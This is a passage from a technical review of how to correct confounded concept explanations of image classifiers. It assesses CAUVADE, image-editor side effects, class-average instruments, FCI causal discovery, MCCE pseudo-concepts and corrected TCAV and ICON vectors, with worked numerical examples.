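An auditor would need the difference between the two probabilities, which the paper does not discuss. The spread of CAUVADE's answers excludes the true difference for both the digits (0.20) and the portraits (0.13), so anyone who treated it as a range for the effect would be wrong in both cases. On the digits, the ordinary generators come closer, but only because this particular confounding raises both probabilities by about the same amount. On the portraits, all three get the sign wrong.

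A model's fit to the data doesn't show how well it predicts the effects of interventions. On the digits, the average squared error per pixel was almost the same at all four settings of γ, between 0.030 and 0.032. The error in the joint frequencies of digit and colour fell from about 0.05 at γ = 0 to 0.008 at γ = 100. The model with γ = 100 matched these frequencies best but made the worst predictions about interventions.

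Falling within the Manski bounds is also weak evidence that a prediction is accurate. In a version with four digits and three colours, all of CAUVADE's predictions were within the bounds. But at γ = 1, the model predicted a blue background for 25–26% of pictures of each digit, while the true share ranged from 18% to 54% depending on the digit.

The results also depended on the number of classes. With two classes, half of the predictions fell outside the bounds, which is impossible for a model that fits the data exactly. With four classes, 26 of the 28 predictions for each digit fell inside. The predictions for digit 0 ranged from 0.39 to 0.74, which includes the true value of 0.40 but covers only about two thirds of the Manski range.

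Chen, Ruan and Zhang do not claim the spread is a complete range, and they acknowledge that the data generally don't identify the hidden confounder. They also note that γ does not measure the strength of the confounding. On the digits, the class frequencies at γ = 1 came closest to those of the hidden coin, but the researchers could check this only because they had chosen the coin. With real photographs, an analyst would have no basis for preferring one value of γ to another.

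The third experiment used chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the concept and the patient's age and the direction of the X-ray beam as the hidden confounder. Chen, Ruan and Zhang compared the generated images with an unconfounded selection of real ones using FID, which measures how far apart the overall statistics of two image collections are, so lower is better. CAUVADE averaged 284, compared with 355 for the VAE and 408 for the ANCM. A model can lower its FID by removing confounding or just by generating sharper X-rays, so these scores don't show that CAUVADE gets the effect of pneumonia right.

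### Unrequested changes by current editors

Editors that follow written instructions start from an existing photograph, so in principle they can copy the road instead of drawing a new one. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* counted how often six such editors changed something the instruction didn't ask for. Each portrait went through four instructions in a row, and a language model recorded eight features, including hair colour, beard and glasses, after every step.

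The editors made an average of about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. On CelebA portraits, the rate ranged from 14 for Nano Banana to 64 for Flux-Dev. Some changes followed a pattern. When the instruction asked for a bob cut, for example, several editors also made the hair straight or brown. The paper attributes this to spurious correlations the editors had learned. The language model's records matched human annotators' records only about 80% of the time, so some of the counted changes may be the model's mistakes. But the count leaves out changes to make-up and facial expression, which could affect a gender classifier.

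Other papers give examples in which the correlation is easy to recognise. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows that an earlier method put dark patches on women's chins when making them look older, because older men in the data more often had beards. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that some fast methods change a person's gender along with their hair colour. Changing both would invalidate Goyal and colleagues' test of blonde hair, because their classifier predicts gender.

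*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three image-editing models with instructions to show people in various jobs and circumstances, without mentioning skin colour. Two language models scored the 5,040 results and rated the skin as lighter in 62–71% of them. The rate was 72–75% for portraits of Indian and Black people and 44% for portraits of White people. Human raters also found differences between groups but saw less lightening overall, so the percentages are probably too high. For one editing model, adding a description of the person's appearance to the instruction greatly reduced unrequested changes of race.

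Editors also differ in how well they preserve the background. In the aerial photographs of *RS-RIE-Bench* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Wan2.7 preserved roads, trees and surrounding buildings relatively well when they edited a single object, while Grok often redrew the whole image. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) automatically restricts which parts of an image the editor can change. This makes edits more localised, but if the editor also shifts the viewpoint, the result can look like two images stitched together.

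A small editing error of this kind can bias the estimate less than a missing label does. Suppose an editor removes the cars from the street photographs but also removes the road from a tenth of the pictures that show one. Of the pictures with a car, 80% show a road, and removing a road lowers the output by 0.2, so the average output falls by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. The estimated effect of cars is then 0.016, which is much closer to the true value of 0 than the 0.10 from adjusting for bicycles. If the editor removed the road every time, the estimate would be 0.16, which is worse than the adjusted estimate.

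Analysts can measure an editor's side effects to find out which kind they have. In *Beyond Target Scores*, Zhou (2026) used a diffusion model to add signs of effusion to chest X-rays step by step, while a classifier scored 14 other findings from 0 to 1. The median change in these scores was 0.46, and the findings most strongly associated with effusion in real X-rays tended to change the most. Limiting these changes during editing reduced the median to 0.20, with hardly any loss of control over the effusion. But the same classifier guided the editor and measured the result, so the test would miss any change the classifier cannot detect. The limits also apply only to the 14 findings, so the editor can still change anything else.

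## Correcting explanations with class labels and causal discovery

Editing images requires a generator, which can add correlations of its own. Other researchers have tried to correct concept explanations using only the photographs, concept labels, class labels and network outputs that an auditor often already has. Some methods correct the labels or the concept vectors, while others look for signs of hidden confounders in the data.

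### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable changes the cause under study but is unrelated to the hidden confounder. Suppose an airline wants to know how its prices affect ticket sales. Holidays raise both prices and demand, so high prices and high sales occur together. *Dual Instrumental Method for Confounded Kernelized Bandits* (2022) gives the example of fuel cost, which influences sales only through the price. If fuel costs are unrelated to holidays, the airline can compare periods of cheap and expensive fuel without having to record the holidays. If expensive fuel raises the average price by €10 and lowers sales by 20 tickets, each extra euro reduces sales by two tickets.

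According to *Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations* (2026), a valid instrument affects the treatment, is not influenced by the hidden confounders and has no direct effect on the outcome. Analysts usually first predict the treatment (price) from the instrument (fuel cost), then use the predicted price to predict the outcome (sales). The predicted price varies only with fuel cost, so the hidden confounder (holidays) does not affect it.

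### Class averages in place of concept labels

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, use an image's class as the instrument. Their method is for concept bottleneck models, which are networks that first predict concepts from an image and then predict the class from those concepts. They worry that the surroundings influence both the image and the concept labels. For example, green light might lead an annotator to record that a black bird has a green back.

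In their causal graph, the class y determines the true concepts d, which shape the image x. A hidden confounder u influences both the image and the recorded concept labels c:

d = f₁(y) + ε_d

c = d + h(u)

x = f₂(u, d) + f₃(y) + ε_x

The ε terms are random noise. If the confounder and the noise in the concepts are independent of the class, they add the same average amount to the labels of every class, so

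E[c | y] = f₁(y) + constant

The algorithm uses these averages as follows:

1. For each class, it computes the average of every concept label.
2. A network learns to predict these averages, instead of the original labels, from the images.
3. A second network learns to predict the class from the predicted concepts, taking into account how uncertain they are.
4. To rank the concepts for an image, the algorithm subtracts each concept's average over all images from its predicted value.

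Bahadori and Heckerman tested this on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for 312 concepts such as wing colour. For 112 of these concepts, predictions from the photograph were more accurate than the species average, which they attribute to noise or hidden confounding. The concepts with the largest gaps all concerned colour. But real differences within a species would have the same effect. A male mallard has a green head and a female has a brown one, so a photograph predicts head colour better than the species does.

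Replacing the labels with class averages raised the mean rank correlation from 0.406 to 0.508 between concepts predicted from photographs and concepts predicted from species. We would expect this increase with or without confounding, because the network had learned to predict the species averages. The correct species was among the network's five best guesses for 49.3% of photographs, up from 39.5%.

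This gain in accuracy also has a simple explanation. Each species has its own list of 312 averages, so a network that learns to predict them also learns to recognise species. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes how concept values between 0 and 1 can carry unintended information about the class. For example, cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, but a network might give "fur" a slightly higher value than "tail" for cats and do the reverse for dogs.

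In another test, Bahadori and Heckerman removed the concepts that each method ranked as least important and retrained the second network. Accuracy stayed higher relative to its starting point with their method. This suggests that their ranking is good at finding concepts that help predict the species, but the test doesn't measure a concept's effect on the image or on an existing classifier.

Their simulations provide more direct evidence. The standard method stayed biased no matter how much data it had, while theirs came closer to the true concepts and recovered them almost perfectly when the class and the confounder affected separate parts of the concept vector. But the simulations made the confounder independent of the class, which is the assumption most in doubt for real photographs.

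### When the surroundings depend on the class

Suppose photographers find one species of brown bird in green forest 80% of the time and another species there 20% of the time. If forest light leads annotators to record a green back in half of the forest photographs, the species averages for "green back" are 0.40 and 0.10, although neither species has a green back. Averaging removes the variation between photographs of the same species but keeps the false difference of 0.30 between species.

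Bird photographs probably violate the assumption in this way. *Weakly Supervised Object Segmentation by Background Conditional Divergence* (2025) uses the same collection and notes that the bird and the background are unlikely to be independent, because species have different habitats. *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification* (2023) found that adding habitats to written bird descriptions improved recognition on this collection by up to 4.63 percentage points on average.

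The graph also conflicts with the usual requirement that an instrument has no direct effect on the outcome, because the term f₃(y) lets the species affect the image other than through the listed concepts, for example through posture. Bahadori and Heckerman deal with this by fitting the path through the concepts first and using the direct path only for what remains. If a species has both a distinctive posture and red wings, the fit can therefore attribute the posture's effect to "red wings". In addition, with only 200 species, a linear model cannot determine separate effects for 312 concepts from their species averages alone.

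Averaging also discards real variation within a class. One annotator recorded a green back on a pelagic cormorant with full certainty, and the method lowered the value from 1.0 to 0.11, close to the species average of 0.12. Bahadori and Heckerman attribute the annotation to reflections and the image's colour, but pelagic cormorants have a greenish sheen in some light, so the annotator may have been right.

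For an existing classifier, Bahadori and Heckerman suggest computing TCAV scores with the averaged labels. This would fail in the first street example, where the averaged "car" label is 0.9 for every image with a bicycle and 0.1 for every image without one. A linear model that learns to predict this label will detect bicycles, so "car" still gets a TCAV score of 1.0. The method assumes that the class causes the concept, as a species causes wing colour, but bicycles do not cause cars. The class usually doesn't cause shortcuts such as plasters on the skin either.

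An analyst could look for a better instrument than the class. In *Automatic Visual Instrumental Variable Learning for Confounding-Resistant Domain Generalization*, Cao, Qiao and colleagues (2025) warn that hand-picked instruments can be badly biased or invalid for images, and propose learning them from the images instead. They aim to classify new kinds of images correctly, not to measure the effects of concepts.

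### Searching for hidden common causes

In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) try to infer from the data which concepts are confounded. They use FCI, an existing algorithm that learns a causal graph while allowing for unrecorded common causes. It needs only the concept labels and the classifier's predictions, so an auditor can use it without access to the network. *DiConStruct*, by Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), also explains a classifier's scores with a graph of concepts, but trains a separate model to produce it.

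FCI starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It deletes an edge whenever the two variables are independent, or become independent when some of the others are held fixed. It then uses the pattern of independences to work out the directions of the remaining edges. Sani and colleagues also tell it that the prediction cannot cause the concepts. An edge between a concept and the prediction can then take three forms:

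| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Concept → prediction | The concept is a cause of the prediction |
| Concept ↔ prediction | The concept is not a cause, but the two share a hidden common cause |
| Concept o→ prediction | The concept is a cause, or there is hidden confounding, or both |

A simulation by Sani and colleagues shows how independence tests can reveal an unrecorded confounder. They generated 5,000 pictures containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. A simulated person's response depended only on vertical bars and circles, and a network learned to predict this response with 81% accuracy. Circles also made rectangles more likely. The researchers then left circles off the list of concepts, which made circles a hidden confounder for rectangles.

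Vertical bars appear in a third of the pictures with a horizontal bar and two thirds of those without. Horizontal bars are therefore correlated with the response, but the correlation disappears once we hold vertical bars fixed, so FCI deletes the edge between horizontal bars and the response. (The paper says the two are independent even without holding vertical bars fixed, which does not match its equations.) FCI keeps the edge between rectangles and the prediction because holding the recorded shapes fixed does not remove the influence of the circles.

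To find the direction of that edge, FCI uses the fact that horizontal bars also make rectangles more likely. If rectangles influenced the prediction, horizontal bars would influence it through them, and would stay correlated with it when only vertical bars were fixed. They do not stay correlated, so rectangles cannot be a cause, and FCI correctly draws a double-headed arrow. The analyst can also infer from this arrow that an important concept is missing from the list, but not which one. FCI leaves the edge between vertical bars and the prediction undecided, even though vertical bars are a cause.

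This reasoning assumes faithfulness, meaning that separate effects do not cancel out exactly. Suppose a car's wheels raise a classifier's score, but the car also hides bicycles, which lowers the score by the same amount. The tests might then find no dependence between the car and the score and delete the edge, even though the classifier responds to cars.

### Birds and chest X-rays

For their first test on real photographs, Sani and colleagues sorted part of the bird collection into nine groups, such as sparrows, and trained a network that classified 86.57% of the test images correctly. They merged the 312 concept labels into 26 attributes, because many combinations of the original labels rarely or never occurred. They ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data and counted how often each attribute had a directed or undecided edge to the prediction. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape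 had such an edge most often.

These attributes are plausible causes, but the type of bird may influence all 26 of them, as well as everything unlabelled in the picture. The output of a network that recognised sparrows by their posture would then correlate with wing pattern too. The type of bird is not in the graph, so it acts as a hidden common cause. It should also keep most of the attributes at least weakly dependent on one another, so some edges may be missing only because there were too few photographs to detect a dependence.

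The second test used 120 chest X-rays with pneumonia, 119 without pneumonia whose reports had "no findings", and a network with 74.55% accuracy. From a list of seven findings, FCI most consistently selected infiltration, effusion and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia. But because the X-rays without pneumonia had no findings, every X-ray with any of the seven findings also had a pneumonia label. Each finding would therefore be correlated with the predictions of any network that could recognise pneumonia, even one that relied on an unlabelled sign such as the patient's position.

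Sani and colleagues also tried LIME and SHAP, two methods that highlight the important regions of an image. These often marked the bird's body or large parts of the lungs. They could not separate wing shape from wing pattern because both occupy the same pixels. FCI can distinguish them if the labels vary separately, but it does not estimate how much either changes the output.

### What an undecided edge tells an auditor

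In the street example with the unlabelled road, cars, bicycles and the output are all correlated with one another, and cars and the output remain correlated when bicycles are held fixed. FCI finds no independence among the three, so it leaves the edge from "car" to the output undecided. This is correct because either cars or the road could explain the data, which adjusting for bicycles did not reveal.

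Labeling another concept might settle the question, but more photographs would not. Suppose a no-parking sign makes cars rarer, is unrelated to roads and bicycles, and does not itself affect the classifier's output. If cars don't affect the output, the signs and the output are independent, and FCI can rule out cars as a cause. If cars do affect it, the signs will normally be correlated with the output. The sign works much like an instrumental variable, so the auditor must again know or find a variable with the right properties.

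An undecided edge is therefore a reason to test the concept by editing images, not evidence that the classifier uses it. The counts for birds and X-rays combine directed and undecided edges, so a concept could appear in every resample even if FCI never ruled out confounding. According to Sani and colleagues, when FCI finds no definite causes, the labels and assumptions are not rich enough to identify any. They suggest checking the graphs with realistic edited images.

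### Pseudo-concepts for missing labels

Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, address missing concepts directly. Their method, the Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer, assumes that a classifier's output is a weighted sum of all the concepts. If some have no labels, it looks for the missing information in the numbers H that a neural network computes from the input. It removes whatever part of H the recorded concepts C can predict:

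pseudo-concepts = (I − P)H, where P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

The matrix P projects onto the recorded concepts, so the pseudo-concepts are uncorrelated with them. A linear model then predicts the classifier's output from both sets of concepts, and the coefficient of each recorded concept is the estimate of that concept's effect.

Gao and Chen tested this on restaurant reviews. People had edited 2,299 reviews to change what they said about food, service, noise or ambiance, which produced a collection of 15,089 texts. The true effect of an edit is the difference between a language model's outputs for the two versions. The table shows the average distance between the estimated and true effects when two of the four aspects had no labels:

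| Language model | Similar real review | Recorded concepts only | Model trained on edited reviews | MCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| RoBERTa | 1.48 | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 | 1.32 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

MCCE was more accurate than a model with only the recorded concepts, and matched a method that needs edited reviews for training. Gao and Chen conclude that the pseudo-concepts reduce the bias from missing concepts. But with ordinary least squares, adding variables uncorrelated with the recorded concepts cannot change those concepts' coefficients.

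The street example shows why. The road is visible in 80% of images with a car and 30% of the others, so we can write road = 0.3 + 0.5 · car + r, where r is the part that cars do not predict. The classifier's output is then

0.1 + 0.6 · bicycle + 0.2 · road = 0.16 + 0.6 · bicycle + 0.1 · car + 0.2 · r

Even an ideal pseudo-concept, r, would not correct the coefficient of "car", which is 0.10 with or without r, although the true effect is 0. The part of the road that occurs with cars causes the bias, and the projection removes exactly this part from the pseudo-concept.

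The errors in the table can still fall because Gao and Chen calculate the effect of an edit by subtracting the actual output before it from the predicted output after it. Suppose we remove the car from images that also show a bicycle. With only the recorded concepts, the estimated effect is −0.14 if the road is visible and +0.06 if it is not. With r included, it is −0.10 in both cases. The average absolute error falls from 0.124 to 0.10, but the average estimate is −0.10 with or without r. Pseudo-concepts therefore make the estimates for individual images more consistent without removing the confounding.

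The linearity assumption is another source of error. If a classifier responded to bicycles only when they were on a road, no single coefficient could describe their effect in every photograph. Gao and Chen tested the method only on text and acknowledge that it needs further tests on other kinds of data.

### Correcting the concept vectors

Newer work on TCAV and related methods tries to stop concept vectors from absorbing correlated concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show how large the problem can be. They trained a linear classifier to detect a concept such as "car", then collected car-free pictures that it misclassified as containing cars. They trained a second classifier to separate these pictures from other car-free ones. Across 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way, without any examples of the concept, detected it with an average accuracy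 of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary ones.

The ordinary "car" vector responded to roads and vegetation in addition to cars. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones, the average accuracy of ordinary vectors fell from 83% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of vectors trained to match the object's outline fell less, from 63% to 59%, or from 73% to 61% in a version that ignored the object's position. Outlines therefore help, but they require more detailed labels and do not work for concepts such as night-time. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the unnatural look of the new pictures.

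*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends a simpler precaution, which is to fit the vector within a single class. If all the example images contain a bicycle, bicycles cannot distinguish those with a car from those without. This is a form of backdoor adjustment for the class label, but unlabelled concepts can still confound the vector. Among the bicycle images, roads are still 50 percentage points more common when there is a car. The vector from the average activation without a car to the average activation with one is then c + 0.5r, where c and r now stand for the directions that encode cars and roads. The classifier's output rises along r, so "car" still gets a TCAV score of 1.0.

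Erogullari and colleagues instead fit the vectors for all labelled concepts together and penalize vectors that are not perpendicular. On CelebA, this made the vectors almost perpendicular with little loss of accuracy on average, although some concepts, such as "young", became harder to detect. In another test, they added timestamps to 40% of the blonde portraits and 0.5% of the others. They also added white boxes, which often appeared with the timestamps. Removing the ordinary timestamp vector from the network's activations reduced the network's accuracy on clean portraits. When they removed the corrected vector instead, the network performed well on both clean and timestamped portraits.

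In the first street example, the vectors for cars and bicycles are 0.5c + 0.4b and 0.4c + 0.5b. Turning both by the same angle until they are perpendicular gives the correct directions, c and b. But the penalty controls only the angle between them. If only the bicycle vector turned, the car vector would keep its bicycle part and its TCAV score of 1.0. The penalty also has no effect on concepts without labels, such as the road.

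ICON, Rane and colleagues' method, analyses all the labelled concepts jointly to measure how much of the variation in a layer each one explains. It finds combinations of concepts that vary with combinations of activations. When correlated concepts explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the concept with the largest weight in the combination. Rane and colleagues chose this rule to reduce false alarms, and acknowledge that the data cannot determine how to divide the shared variation.

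In simulations with known answers, ICON's error in the last layer before the output was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. For a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy, ICON attributed the output mainly to sex. After the network was retrained on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, which supports ICON's result.

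For the street classifier with the unlabelled road, ICON would attribute about 93% of the variation in the output to bicycles and 0.7% to cars, leaving 6% unexplained. The unexplained 6% is a useful sign that something may be missing. But cars would also get less than 1% if they had a real effect of 0.10 on the classifier's output, so a low share does not distinguish a false effect from a small real one.

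### What each method estimates

ICON's shares also depend on how common a concept is. If a plaster always raises a skin-cancer score by 0.8, its CaCE is 0.8 whether plasters appear in 1% or 50% of the images. The variation it causes is about 25 times smaller in the first case. The other methods also answer different questions from CaCE, or answer the same one only under extra assumptions:

| Method | Result | Relation to CaCE |
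|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck with class averages | Ranking of concepts | Describes a new network's prediction of the class, not an existing classifier |
| Graph from FCI | Cause, not a cause or undecided | Can show whether there is an effect, but not its size |
| MCCE | Coefficient for each recorded concept | Equals CaCE if effects add up and missing concepts are uncorrelated with the recorded ones |
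| TCAV with a corrected vector | Share of images whose score rises along the vector | Shows the direction of a small change in the activations, not the size of the effect |
| ICON | Share of a layer's variation | Depends on how common the concept is as well as on its effect |
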